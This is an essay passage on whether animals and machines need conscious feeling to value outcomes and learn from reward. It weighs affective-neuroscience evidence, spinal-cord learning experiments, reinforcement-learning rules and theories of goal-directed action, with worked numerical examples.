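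He illustrates the point with one of Veit's Benthamite creatures. Yesterday it felt discomfort, moved and happened to take in some nutrients. If it has kept nothing from that episode, today's discomfort might only make it flop around. It also has no conscious perception of its surroundings, so its feelings could attach only to its own behaviour, not to the food or predators that matter. If it had no unconscious senses either, it could connect feeling good only with movements such as grasping or going left. That wouldn't help much, because food isn't reliably on the left.

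Pober concludes that some system for storing values probably came before feeling. This system needn't have been able to learn at first, and might have held only the values the animal was born with.

Pober also considers the objection that a reward is by definition pleasant, so no reward system could have existed before pleasure. He replies that reward processing can happen without felt pleasure, and that unfelt evaluations can drive it. A subtler version of the objection is that the whole animal makes the choice, so whatever prompts the choice must be available to the whole animal, including its consciousness. Pober answers that unconscious processes influence our decisions all the time.

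In the example, the stored values are the number 3 and the two settings of *h*, and the momentary state is the total of 9. Pober is right that the total would be useless without the stored values. But Veit could accept this and say that the animal feels the total. Storing a value may even be simple. If an animal's nerves are wired so that sugar always produces the same good feeling, the wiring keeps the value constant, and that seems to count as an inborn stored value by Pober's standard. The storage argument therefore shows that feeling can't be the whole currency, but not that the part used at the moment of choice was unfelt.

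The evidence on timing is also thin. Pober says the reward system goes back at least to the common ancestor of all mammals, which lived hundreds of millions of years after the Cambrian began. Learning from good and bad outcomes is presumably much older, since pond snails can do it, but whether learning or feeling appeared first is still disputed. Pober's most damaging point doesn't depend on which came first. To explain why feeling evolved, Veit has to show what an animal gains from having a conscious currency beyond what it gains from having a currency at all. Pober thinks Veit might still manage this, perhaps by developing his remarks on the role of feeling in agency.

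### Veit's answers to his critics

In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit replies to several other critics and leaves his answer to Pober for a later article, but two of the replies bear on the dispute.

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2025), in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, objects that Veit sometimes writes as if the feel of a state were what moves the animal. That would require an exchange office in the mind, where an inner subject receives the feeling, registers its worth and acts on it. Veit denies that he needs one, and calls the currency "not Cartesian but cybernetic". He says that to feel bad is to be in a regulatory state that coordinates the whole body for action, and that "feeling" describes what it is like to be such a system from the inside. On his view, feeling has no causal power beyond that of the regulatory state.

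This gives Veit a possible answer to Pober. If the feeling and the regulatory state are the same thing, as water and H₂O are, he doesn't have to find a separate benefit for the feeling. But he then needs to say which evaluating states are felt, since he agrees that many are not. He allows, for instance, that sea slugs and their relatives may be unconscious even though they can evaluate. Coordination of the whole body might be the dividing line, but our simulated rat has one body and one score, and few people would say it feels anything.

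Veit's position doesn't settle what an engineer should expect either. He favours a mixture of two views, one identifying feeling with what a system does and the other with the material that does it. A machine that regulated itself as an animal does would have feelings if only the function matters, but could feel nothing if the material matters too. Veit thinks it is too early to choose.

Veit also replies to Daichi Suzuki, who asks what a creature with feelings but no conscious senses would be evaluating. Veit answers that nervous systems processed sensory information long before any of it was conscious, and that a feeling could tell a Cambrian animal to continue or stop an action without the animal being conscious of the action or its surroundings. This also helps against Pober, because a stop signal can be useful to an animal that remembers nothing, such as one that crawls into harmful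 water and turns back when it feels bad. But such a signal applies only to the current action. To choose between two patches before visiting either, the simulated rat needs values for things it isn't yet experiencing, and choices like that were the reason for wanting a common currency.

Veit also treats trade-offs as a test of feeling. He would want evidence that sea slugs and their relatives have complicated lives and can trade one need against another before confidently attributing feelings to them. The simulated rat trades one need against another in every choice it makes, so the ability alone can't show that an animal feels. It is evidence of feeling only for someone who already has reason to think that animals make trade-offs by feeling.

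### One scale or a list of priorities

Orderly choices don't require a single scale, though we have assumed so far that animals use one. The simulated rat could instead follow a short list of rules. It rejects any trip with a risk above 4%. If it is hungry, it takes the remaining trip with the most food, and otherwise it stays in the nest. This agent goes to the far patch when hungry, stays in the nest when nearly full and switches to the near patch when the hawk arrives. It makes the same three choices as the agent with the scores, without putting food and danger on one scale.

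We have to change the amounts to tell the two agents apart. If there are 30 grams of food beside the hawk, the hungry scoring agent gives the trip 37 points and goes, while the agent with the rules would refuse any amount. Swiergiel and Cabanac's experiment couldn't distinguish them because it kept the cold constant and offered one food at a time. The result with the hungry mice that kept collecting drops in front of the "monster" doesn't distinguish them either, since a rule that tolerates more danger when energy is low would produce the same behaviour.

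An animal that accepts more danger for more food might still trade food against cold at an unrelated rate. A stricter test would check whether its exchange rates are consistent. For the hungry scoring agent, half a gram of food cancels out a minute of cold, and one and a half grams cancel out one percentage point of risk, so a point of risk must be equivalent to three minutes of cold. If an animal's choices between cold and danger matched the rate predicted from its choices about food, that would be good evidence for a single scale. If they didn't, the animal would have several local scales, and Veit and Pober would both be explaining a single scale that it doesn't have.

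Some work on rats supports a shared scale for at least some rewards. *On the neural computation of utility* draws on experiments that related the rewarding effect of electrical brain stimulation to that of tastes. It explains the rats' choices with utility, a measure of value borrowed from economics, and treats the animals as "rational consumers" who prefer more of a good thing to less. A pulse of current has no taste or calories, so if a rat can weigh it against a drink, the rat presumably evaluates both on a common scale. Utility is a form of evaluation, but the term doesn't imply that the rat enjoys either reward. A scale that covers these two rewards also may not extend to cold and predators.

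The octopus, one of Veit's own examples, may not weigh everything on a single scale. Most of its neurons are in its arms, which make some decisions independently, and even an isolated arm will pull away from something harmful. Veit argues that sending every decision through a central brain would be too slow, and he thinks the animal may switch between unified and divided experience as the task requires. An arm exploring a crevice could then evaluate things locally, and the octopus would need a common scale only for decisions that involve the whole body, such as whether to leave its den while a predator is near.

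## Learning from reward and punishment

The simulated rat that chose between two patches of food never learned anything, because its programmer had set all its values in advance. A living rat is born with some values but must learn many others by finding out which actions bring food and which bring pain. Psychologists call this instrumental learning, and Jaak Panksepp thought it depended on affect. In his view, a rat repeats a rewarded action because the reward felt good and avoids a punished one because the punishment felt bad.

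### Panksepp's evidence

*Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) starts from experiments that stimulate the brain electrically. When an experimenter passes a current through certain small regions beneath the cortex, an animal may attack, flee or start exploring, although nothing around it has changed. Panksepp sorted these reactions into seven kinds and attributed each to its own network. He wrote the names in capitals to show he meant brain circuits, not everyday emotions. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) summarises what each network does.

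| System | What it moves an animal to do | How it feels, on Panksepp's view |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore and look for resources | Pleasant |
| RAGE | Compete for resources and defend them | Unpleasant |
| FEAR | Escape from danger and avoid it | Unpleasant |
| LUST | Find a mate and reproduce | Pleasant |
| CARE | Nurture offspring | Pleasant |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Call for and return to companions | Unpleasant |
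| PLAY | Wrestle, run and chase | Pleasant |

The stimulation also matters to the animals. For his dissertation, Panksepp used it to make rats either attack another rat in apparent rage or kill a mouse like a predator, with a "quiet bite". The rats worked to turn off the current that caused the rage but to turn on the one that caused the quiet bite, which later research traced to the SEEKING system. An observer who saw only the attacks could easily have missed this difference. Rats also make short chirps at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear, when something good seems to be happening. The rats would stimulate themselves at every site where stimulation produced these chirps.

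Most of this behaviour survives the loss of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that many scientists regard as the seat of consciousness. Davis and Montag describe experiments on rats that lost theirs soon after birth. Six of eight females still raised their litters. In another experiment, 16 graduate students watched two young rats play for half an hour and tried to tell which one had no cortex. Most picked the wrong rat. Young rats pinned each other 73% less often after damage to a much smaller area in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Rats without a cortex still find stimulation of the deeper regions rewarding, so its rewarding effect doesn't depend on the cortex.

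When surgeons stimulate comparable sites in human patients, the patients report strong feelings that often seem to arise for no reason. Stimulating the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, arouses intense feelings that fade soon after the current stops.

Panksepp concludes that other mammals feel their emotions, as people do, since they have the same circuits and will work to turn them on or off. He says that "reinforcement" is a procedure for training animals, and that a brain process of that name is only a conjecture, whereas we know that affects exist. In his view, what psychologists call reinforcement is the way affective circuits cause lasting changes in behaviour. The alternative, he thinks, is that a "spooky unconscious process" makes rewards work in rats, although people feel theirs.

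Panksepp says that to prove him wrong, someone would have to show routinely that rewards and punishments in humans are typically unconscious, and that no such body of evidence exists. Experiments on whether people can learn from rewards they don't consciously see bear directly on this. If a few kinds of reward worked on people without being felt, Panksepp could still be right about most rewards in most mammals, because his test is about what is typical. But those cases would disprove the stronger claim that no reward can work unless someone feels it.

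The stimulation experiments are good evidence that the circuits supply rewards and punishments, but weaker evidence that the feeling causes the learning. If a current causes both a pleasant feeling and a change in the connections that control behaviour, the person will report pleasure and repeat the action, even if the pleasure contributed nothing to the learning. Panksepp would reject this distinction, because he thinks that the emotional behaviour and the feeling are two aspects of the same brain activity. Yet he also mentions that animals under full anaesthesia still show some signs of emotional arousal, such as the sniffing that goes with SEEKING. If an anaesthetised rat feels nothing, at least part of what the circuit does can happen without the feeling.

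### LeDoux's survival circuits

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux studies many of the same circuits but interprets them differently. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), he calls them survival circuits. They handle defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. Their function is to control behaviour, and they affect feelings only indirectly.

A tone that has regularly come before food can make a rat eat even when it is full, and a hungry rat will learn to press a bar just to hear the tone. If the tone has come before a shock, the rat freezes on hearing it, presses less for food, and will learn a new action that turns the tone off. LeDoux describes all of this without mentioning fear or pleasure: a stimulus activates a survival circuit, which triggers inborn responses, steers actions and strengthens new ones. LeDoux (2014) objects even to the standard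 term "fear conditioning", because it blurs the difference between feeling afraid and the unconscious processes that control defence.

In LeDoux's theory of feelings, an active survival circuit arouses the brain and body, directs attention and brings back relevant memories. A person feels afraid when this overall state enters a "cognitive workspace" and the person recognises the state for what it is. The workspace is a system in the frontal and parietal cortex that makes information available for thought. Most other mammals lack one important part of it, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. LeDoux allows that they may still have cruder good or bad feelings, but he thinks we have no way to check.

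Panksepp had already argued against theories in which the cortex creates feelings by reading out what happens below it. If they were right, he argued, stimulating the cortex should easily produce rewards and punishments. But stimulating small areas of an animal's neocortex produces no robust reward or punishment, and the lower regions need the least current to produce these effects. He also thought it simpler to suppose that feelings arise in the lower circuits themselves than to add a step in which the cortex reads them out. Davis and Montag also cite children born without a cerebral cortex, who smile and laugh at things they enjoy, and fuss, cry or arch their backs at things they don't.

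These are good reasons to think that reward depends on the deeper circuits, but LeDoux agrees with that. The site that needs the least current may be where the process starts, and the feeling could still arise later and elsewhere. People who describe their feelings during stimulation generally have a working cortex, so their reports fit both theories. We can observe only behaviour in the rats and children without a cortex, and LeDoux would attribute that to survival circuits anyway. A person who had no cortical workspace but could still report a feeling would settle the question, but reporting probably needs the workspace.

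Part of the dispute is about words. Scarantino, in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, proposes using "fear" and "anger" for the states that move an animal to act, whether or not it feels them. Panksepp and LeDoux could then both say that a rat is afraid while still disagreeing about whether it feels that fear.

### The reward-prediction-error rule

Panksepp had a point when he complained that "reinforcement" names a procedure and explains nothing. Reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn by trial and error, offers an explanation in the form of a rule. The program stores a value *V*(*s*) for each situation *s*, which estimates how much reward will follow. After each step, it works out how wrong the estimate was:

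δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the situation it is in now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The program then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

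new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + αδ

Suppose a light comes on and a food pellet worth 1 follows, which ends the trial, so *V*(*s*′) is 0. The program currently gives the light a value of 0.5, and α is 0.2. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying the error by α gives 0.1, so the light's value rises to 0.6.

Now a tone with a value of 0 starts to come before the light. With γ at 0.9, the error when the light appears is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.54. The value of the tone rises to about 0.11 before any food has arrived. This is how a tone can become worth working for, as it did for the rats that pressed a bar to hear it. If the pellet then does not come, the error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and the value of the light falls to 0.48.

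The rule also works on the two-cup task that the robot with one bit of memory failed. If one cup holds food on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, their values settle at around 0.8 and 0.2. A program that usually picks the cup with the higher value will usually pick the better one. When the experimenter swaps the cups, a run of empty visits lowers the value of the cup that had been better. The program will then switch, as long as it sometimes tries the other cup.

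Dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to do something similar. In recordings by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, summarised in *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026), these neurons fired faster than usual when a reward was better than predicted, at their usual rate when it was as predicted, and more slowly when it was worse. This pattern matches δ, though dopamine seems to have more to do with "wanting" a reward than with "liking" it.

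So rewards could change behaviour through a process that consists of a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. No term in it stands for a feeling, so we can explain how rewards change behaviour without first deciding whether anyone feels them. As with the equation for mice fleeing a dark disc, the lack of such a term doesn't prove that a brain following the rule feels nothing.

The learning rule needs only a quantity, *r*, that is larger for better outcomes. A programmer can specify *r* directly, but something in a rat's brain has to make sugar count as good and a shock as bad. Panksepp could say that this something is affect, and LeDoux would say that it is survival circuits. Even if pleasure supplies *r* in rats, an engineer could supply it another way.

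### Learning below a cut spinal cord

Rats can learn a simple action without the brain's involvement. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews decades of work on what the spinal cord can do without the brain. In the experiments on instrumental learning, researchers cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper back, blocking all nerve signals along it between the brain and the hind legs. Training began the next day, according to *Metaplasticity and behavior*.

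*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the set-up, in which a rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down, and a wire on one paw touches salt water whenever the leg is extended. The contact completes a circuit that shocks a muscle in the leg strongly enough to make the leg bend. Bending lifts the wire out of the water and stops the shock. *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* reports that rats learn within a 30-minute session to keep the leg bent, which reduces the amount of shock, and that they relearn this faster later.

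To test whether the shocks alone had stiffened the leg, researchers paired each of these rats with another that received the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of its own leg's position. *Role of Descending Serotonergic Fibers in the Development of Pathophysiology* reports that these partners did not learn to keep their legs bent. They also failed to learn this later, when the researchers shocked the other leg and the rats could have stopped the shocks by bending it. Since both groups had received the same shocks, the difference must have come from the link between the leg's position and the shock.

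In some earlier experiments, the brain did the learning and the spinal cord only stored the result. Researchers gave animals with intact spinal cords food for strengthening a reflex, and the reflex stayed stronger after the researchers cut the cord. In the experiments with leg shocks, the cord was already cut when training began, so the cord itself had to detect the link.

This learning is very limited. It involves one leg and one painful stimulus, and the shock already makes the leg bend, so the cord only has to learn to hold that position rather than discover a new action. The cord doesn't choose between goals or adjust its behaviour when an outcome changes in value. In a more impressive result, cats with cut spinal cords slowly recovered the ability to step on a treadmill and adjusted to its speed, but Grau and colleagues presume that the training reawakened a dormant circuit rather than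 teaching the cats to step.

The rat's brain presumably received no pain signals from the leg, since people whose spinal cord is completely cut in the upper back can't feel what happens below the waist. The cord might have felt something, and no experiment can rule that out. But Panksepp locates affect in circuits of the midbrain and above, all of which are above the cut. On his theory, the cord therefore learned from punishment without affect, so reinforcement can't always depend on affective circuits. His claim might still hold for learning that involves the brain.

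### Would anything be worth doing?

A different argument for feeling is based on motivation. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, ask why we would do anything "if the doing was not doing something to us". Their answer, which they call phenomenal worthiness, is that experiences have value in themselves and that conscious beings act to have some experiences and avoid others.

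Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry compare a hospital patient fed through a drip with one who eats a meal. Both get nutrients, but only the second tastes the food, and people care about taste for its own sake. A slug, which they assume is unconscious, values each food according to its nutrients. If the slug could enjoy its food, it might come to prefer a food that was no better for it. They think this explains why people do things with little evolutionary benefit, such as parachuting from cliffs and buildings. The jumpers value the thrill more than their safety. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was also rewarded for winning, but Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry say that winning meant nothing to it.

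"Worth doing" can mean that an action matters to the one who does it, or that its value is high enough to make the system do it. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry make a good case that the first requires experience, and they are probably right. But an engineer who wants a machine to forage and explore needs only the second, which was enough for AlphaGo to win at Go. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry concede that valuation need not be conscious, and that most models of learning from reward succeed without mentioning experience.

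BASE jumping also does not show that the value has to be felt, because any stand-in for what is good for an animal can fail to match what is actually good for it. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Walter's tortoises would probably have kept entering a hutch after its charger was removed. A program that earns points for speed and height might well jump off a cliff.

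Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also use the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but feels nothing. They ask whether you would become one for a large reward, and expect you to refuse, as most people probably would. That refusal shows how much we value experience. But they also say that zombies would lack the motivation to do anything. A being that did nothing would not function exactly like a person, so it wouldn't be a zombie in their sense. They could reply that zombies are impossible, because whatever functions like a person must have experiences. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because the fact that we care about our experiences doesn't show it.

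Two of these researchers return to the subject in *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga et al., 2025). They and their colleagues suggest, much as Veit does, that feelings first evolved as signals of what helps or harms an animal. They distinguish pain from nociception, the nerves' detection of damage. We pull a hand off a hot stove before the pain begins, so the reflex doesn't need pain. But without pain, they argue, we could not learn why we shouldn't touch the stove again. They point to pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients notice an injury but don't mind it, and fail to protect themselves even from lasting damage.

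The rats with cut spinal cords count against the simplest version of this argument, because their legs learned to avoid shock with nociception alone. Moncoucy and colleagues can reply that they mean something more demanding, such as recognising a new danger from its resemblance to an old one. They also extend their claim to simple instrumental learning, but for that they rely on experiments with people. Pain asymbolia supports them up to a point, since patients lose both the unpleasantness of pain and the urge to protect themselves. But the brain damage that removes the unpleasantness may also remove the evaluation that moves people to protect themselves. If so, we can't tell which of the two losses harms the patients.

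Moncoucy and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could, in principle, do everything they attribute to feeling. They add that, leaving philosophical zombies aside, this would take a world with a different evolutionary history from ours. Their claim is therefore about how animals evolved. Robots don't share that history, so the argument doesn't show that engineers must build in feeling.

### Is the error signal itself a feeling?

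In a paper for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Berg denies that learning and feeling can occur separately. Berg argues that felt valence is goal-relative prediction error, the signal that measures progress towards or away from a goal. On this view, we call the same process optimisation when we observe it from outside and experience when we are the system that is learning.

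Berg's argument begins with the mathematics of learning. If a neural network makes an error of 0.3, that number alone isn't enough to improve the network. Training also requires knowing whether to raise or lower each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Berg says that all learning needs such signed information, and that the sign can't be separated from the feeling of good or bad.

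The first part is correct, but the signs in a neural network don't mean good or bad. An error might cause the network to raise one parameter and lower another, and neither change is more pleasant than the other. If a programmer stored the second parameter as its negative and adjusted the formulas to match, the network would behave and learn exactly as before, but it would raise the stored value instead of lowering it. So the sign depends partly on how someone wrote the program, which is presumably not true of a feeling.

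Reward prediction errors fit the argument better, because a positive error means that the outcome was better than expected. But they don't fit Berg's own example of an animal that expects a large penalty and gets it, which Berg says is not surprised but still feels bad. If the penalty is −10 and the animal expected exactly that, the error is δ = −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0, so the animal learns nothing and the bad feeling can't be δ. Berg could say that the feeling measures the distance from the goal instead of the distance from what the animal expected. But then the feeling is no longer the signal that drives learning in the standard rule, and the dopamine recordings, which track expectations, no longer support the identity.

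Berg identifies valence with signed evaluation mainly because that is the simplest explanation. In the same way, it made more sense for scientists to say that heat is the motion of molecules than that the two merely go together. Valence and signed evaluation are both positive or negative, come in degrees and relate to goals. Berg adds that the two change together in every brain system examined so far. In one experiment, participants received a fixed dose of a painkiller while researchers applied a fixed amount of heat. Expecting relief doubled the drug's benefit, and expecting more pain abolished it. In another study, with more than 18,000 participants, people's moment-to-moment happiness followed their recent expectations and prediction errors.

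These findings show that evaluation and feeling are closely related in people. But they come from people who were awake and could say how they felt, so they don't establish whether evaluation is felt where nobody can report it. Scientists could measure an object's temperature without knowing anything about its molecules, and then check whether temperature matched molecular motion. We have no comparable independent measure of feeling in a rat's spinal cord or a small program. Berg's survey also leaves out the spinal experiments, in which a signal that distinguishes shock from no shock changes behaviour. Berg would have to say that the severed cord feels something, although a person with the same injury would report not feeling the shock.

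In Berg's view, a thermostat doesn't feel, because it compares the temperature with a target but never learns to respond differently. A simple reinforcement-learning program does learn, and Berg attributes minimal consciousness to it. Training a large AI system would then involve billions of feelings, most of them bad, because each correction starts from an error. But whether most would be bad depends on which quantity is taken to determine valence. Joffily and Coricelli, whose related theory Berg discusses, tie valence to whether a certain kind of error is rising or falling. By that standard, a training run in which the error kept shrinking would be mostly pleasant.

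Berg proposes removing the parts of an AI system that compute goal-relative error, to see whether it stops learning and stops giving coherent reports of good and bad feelings at the same time. Researchers could also reverse the sign of the error signal and see whether the reports reverse too. It is to the theory's credit that negative results would count against it, but positive results would be hard to interpret. A language model learns from human writing how people talk about feelings, and its reports could depend on the error signal even if it felt nothing.

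Berg is clearly offering a hypothesis about real experience, but the decisive step in the argument redefines the word "feeling". Berg describes a system that registers an outcome as bad for its goal and learns to avoid it, and says that this is "already a description of a system with negative valence". That is true if valence means evaluation, as it does for Carruthers. It doesn't follow that the system feels bad, which is what Berg needs to show. Berg replies that words such as "good" and "bad" already belong to the vocabulary of feeling. But we can describe the program with the light and the tone without those words, by saying that a number went up from 0.5 to 0.6.

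Even if Berg is right, the theory doesn't make the engineer's task harder. A machine that learned by the reward-prediction-error rule would have feelings as soon as it began to learn, without anyone having to design them.

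## Changing goals when bodily needs change

The reward-prediction-error rule does not update stored values as soon as an animal's needs change. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food, and its brain has stored a value of 0.6 for pressing. If the rat then eats until it is full, the value stays at 0.6 until the rat presses again and receives pellets that are now worth less to it. An animal that learned only by this rule would keep working for food it no longer needed.

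When a rat's bodily needs change, it sometimes changes its goals and sometimes doesn't. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine tried to explain the difference, and their theory is the most specific proposal about what feeling does for flexible choice. They think a rat can change its goals only after it has felt how good or bad the food is while its body is in the new state.

### Habits and goal-directed actions

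In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) distinguish two kinds of action that can look identical from outside. A habit is a direct link between a situation and a response. Rewards strengthen the link, but the response doesn't depend on any knowledge of the reward. A goal-directed action depends on knowing its result and how much that result is worth.

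Outcome devaluation can tell them apart, but an animal that has eaten its fill might press less simply because it is full. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (2026) describes a version of the test that controls for this in mice trained to press a lever for purified pellets. Before the test, the mice had an hour of unlimited access to either those pellets or their usual grain, and the next day the researchers swapped the foods. The mice could fill up on either food, so if they press less after pellets than after grain, fullness alone can't be the reason.

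A program could pass this test by storing two facts, that the lever brings a pellet and that a pellet is worth 10. If the pellet's worth drops to 1, the value of pressing falls at once. A habit stores only a single strength for pressing, with no separate value for the pellet that could be changed. In animals, hunger does not seem to set the pellet's worth directly for goal-directed actions.

### Working for food without needing it

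In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then made them less hungry and tested them without delivering food. The drop in hunger had no detectable effect on how much the rats pressed unless they had earlier eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

The same thing happens in reverse. The review *Animal emotion* describes how Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a new food, either high-protein pellets or a sugary solution. When he later tested some of them hungry, they pressed no more than the others. Rats that had already tried one of the foods while hungry did change how much they pressed. Burton and Balleine report similar results for thirst, warmth and sex. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to get pellets and sugar water, one by pressing a lever and the other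 by pulling a chain. When the rats were thirsty instead, they worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

*Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan, 2001) describes a more complicated experiment that separates two actions in a sequence. Hungry rats learned to perform one action and then a second to get a pellet. Some of the rats later ate a few pellets, either when hungry or when full, with nothing to press or pull. The researchers then tested the rats without giving them any food.

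| Rats at the test | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Usual rate | Usual rate |
| Full | Usual rate | Reduced |
| Full, had eaten pellets again while hungry | Usual rate | Reduced |
| Full, had eaten pellets again while full | Reduced | Reduced |

The rats in the last two rows were all full at the test and had eaten pellets again beforehand. They differed only in how hungry they had been during that meal. They had no chance to learn anything new about the actions while eating, so the value of the pellets must have changed.

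The second action dropped without any such meal. Dickinson and Balleine attribute this to Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one thing signals another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell signalled food. They think signals close to the food mainly control the second action, and that bodily needs directly affect responses to such signals.

These results also change how we should interpret the usual devaluation test. The mice that filled up on pellets ate them while becoming full, so they had the experience that Dickinson and Balleine consider necessary.

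### The hedonic interface

Dickinson and Balleine explain this with the hedonic interface theory, in which the brain has two systems that don't share all their information. One responds to bodily needs and makes food pleasant to a hungry animal. The other plans actions and stores the fact that the lever brings pellets, but has no direct access to hunger. When the animal eats a pellet, it feels how pleasant the pellet is in its current state, and the planning system stores this as the pellet's value. Dickinson and Balleine call this step incentive learning in *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994).

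*An Interface Problem*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the explanation that evolution left the planning system so poorly informed because this frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation". For example, someone who has just had lunch can still shop for dinner. The slides suggest that we are aware of bodily states such as hunger because this awareness links our preferences to our needs, but only loosely.

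According to the theory, feeling is needed only to set the value of an outcome, and only when the animal meets that outcome in its new bodily state. Habits and responses to signals don't require it. Even in goal-directed action, the theory holds that the stored value is free of affect, so a rat could choose between two levers without feeling anything at that moment, provided that it had felt something earlier. Moncoucy and colleagues, whose theory is otherwise compatible with this one, are unsure about that claim.

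The theory's precision also makes it testable, up to a point. If full rats had stopped working for pellets without first eating them while full, that would have been evidence against the theory. But the experiments show only that a rat needs to have eaten the pellets. That the rat consciously felt how good they were is an inference. Eating a pellet also produces a taste, signals from the gut and automatic reactions of the face and mouth, and any of these could update the pellet's value in the planning system. Burton and Balleine describe rats that became more willing to eat or drink something with a particular taste after researchers had paired that taste with nutrients delivered straight into the gut or a vein. Signals from inside the body can apparently raise the value of a taste, although these experiments measured eating and drinking rather than goal-directed actions.

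The word "hedonic" doesn't necessarily imply conscious feeling either. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) also describes pleasure as an interface between sensation and goal-directed action, but it defines pleasure as a "liking" reaction to reward. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts*, puts "liking" in quotation marks to distinguish a basic brain process, which may be unconscious, from the conscious feeling. An interface consisting of this basic process would explain the rats' behaviour just as well as one consisting of conscious feeling.

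People's reports give the conscious version some support. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) says that people who have eaten their fill of a food rate its pleasantness as zero and no longer want it, though they usually still want other foods. But like Cabanac's ratings, these reports don't show that the pleasure drives the choice. To test that, researchers would need people whose goals changed after eating even though the food felt no different to them.

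### Approaching salt before tasting it as good

Rats can also begin to want something they have only ever found disgusting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls. One lever appeared just before an implanted tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

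Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats injections that mimicked a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared again, but without liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and were soon sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, while the other two levers became no more attractive. Several days later, when the rats had enough sodium again, the salt lever had lost much of its appeal.

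Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model that recalculates a signal's value each time the animal meets it. Leaving aside later rewards, the model adds log κ to the learned value, where κ depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value stays the same. If the lever's learned value is −2 and a lack of salt raises κ to 20, the lever's value becomes about 1, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Multiplying the learned value by the strength of the need couldn't make it positive, because a negative number multiplied by a positive number is still negative.

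So a need can change the value of something without the animal first feeling how good it is in the new state. This does not refute Dickinson and Balleine, because their theory is only about actions that an animal chooses for their results. During training, the salt water arrived whether or not the rat touched the lever, so the rats had no reason to think that pressing would bring salt. They were approaching a signal, and Dickinson and Balleine had already said that needs affect responses to signals directly. Robinson and Berridge accept this distinction, and cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it again.

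But the line between the two kinds of behaviour isn't always clear. Robinson and Berridge also mention rats that, when they lacked sodium, pressed a lever more because it had previously delivered salt. They explain this by treating such a lever as a signal as well as a tool. That may be right, but the lever and chain in the experiment with thirsty rats were presumably signals too, and thirst didn't make the rats favour the one that had brought sugar water. If defenders of the theory can classify any immediate change as a response to a signal, no result could count against the theory. They need a way to identify goal-directed actions that doesn't depend on whether the animal had to taste the food again.

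The rats approached the salt lever almost as soon as it appeared. Over 80% of them also made "liking" movements, such as sticking out their tongues, before they had tasted any salt in the new state, but these movements came near the end of the lever's appearance. This order fits better with a need that acts directly on the value of the signal than with the lever making the rats imagine the taste and feel how good it would now be, although a feeling might begin before it shows in the face.

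### Drive as distance from a set point

Engineers don't have to leave a gap between needs and goals. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by its effect on the body. Homeostasis is the process that keeps bodily variables, such as temperature and energy, within the range that survival requires. In their model, each variable has an ideal level, or set point, and "drive" is the distance between the body's current state and the set points. An outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive and punishing if it increases it:

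reward = drive before − drive after

The general formula for drive has two adjustable exponents. If both are 2, it gives ordinary straight-line distance. For an agent that needs energy and water, with both set points at 10,

drive = √((10 − energy)² + (10 − water)²)

Suppose the agent has 4 units of energy and 9 of water, written as (4, 9). Its drive is √(36 + 1), or about 6.08. A meal that adds 3 units of energy takes it to (7, 9) and lowers its drive to about 3.16, so the meal is worth 2.92. Later, after eating well but drinking little, the agent is at (9, 4). The same meal would take it to (12, 4), which is further from the set points than before.

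| State (energy, water) | Drive | Reward for a meal (+3 energy) | Reward for a drink (+3 water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9) | 6.08 | 2.92 | −0.24 |
| (9, 4) | 6.08 | −0.24 | 2.92 |

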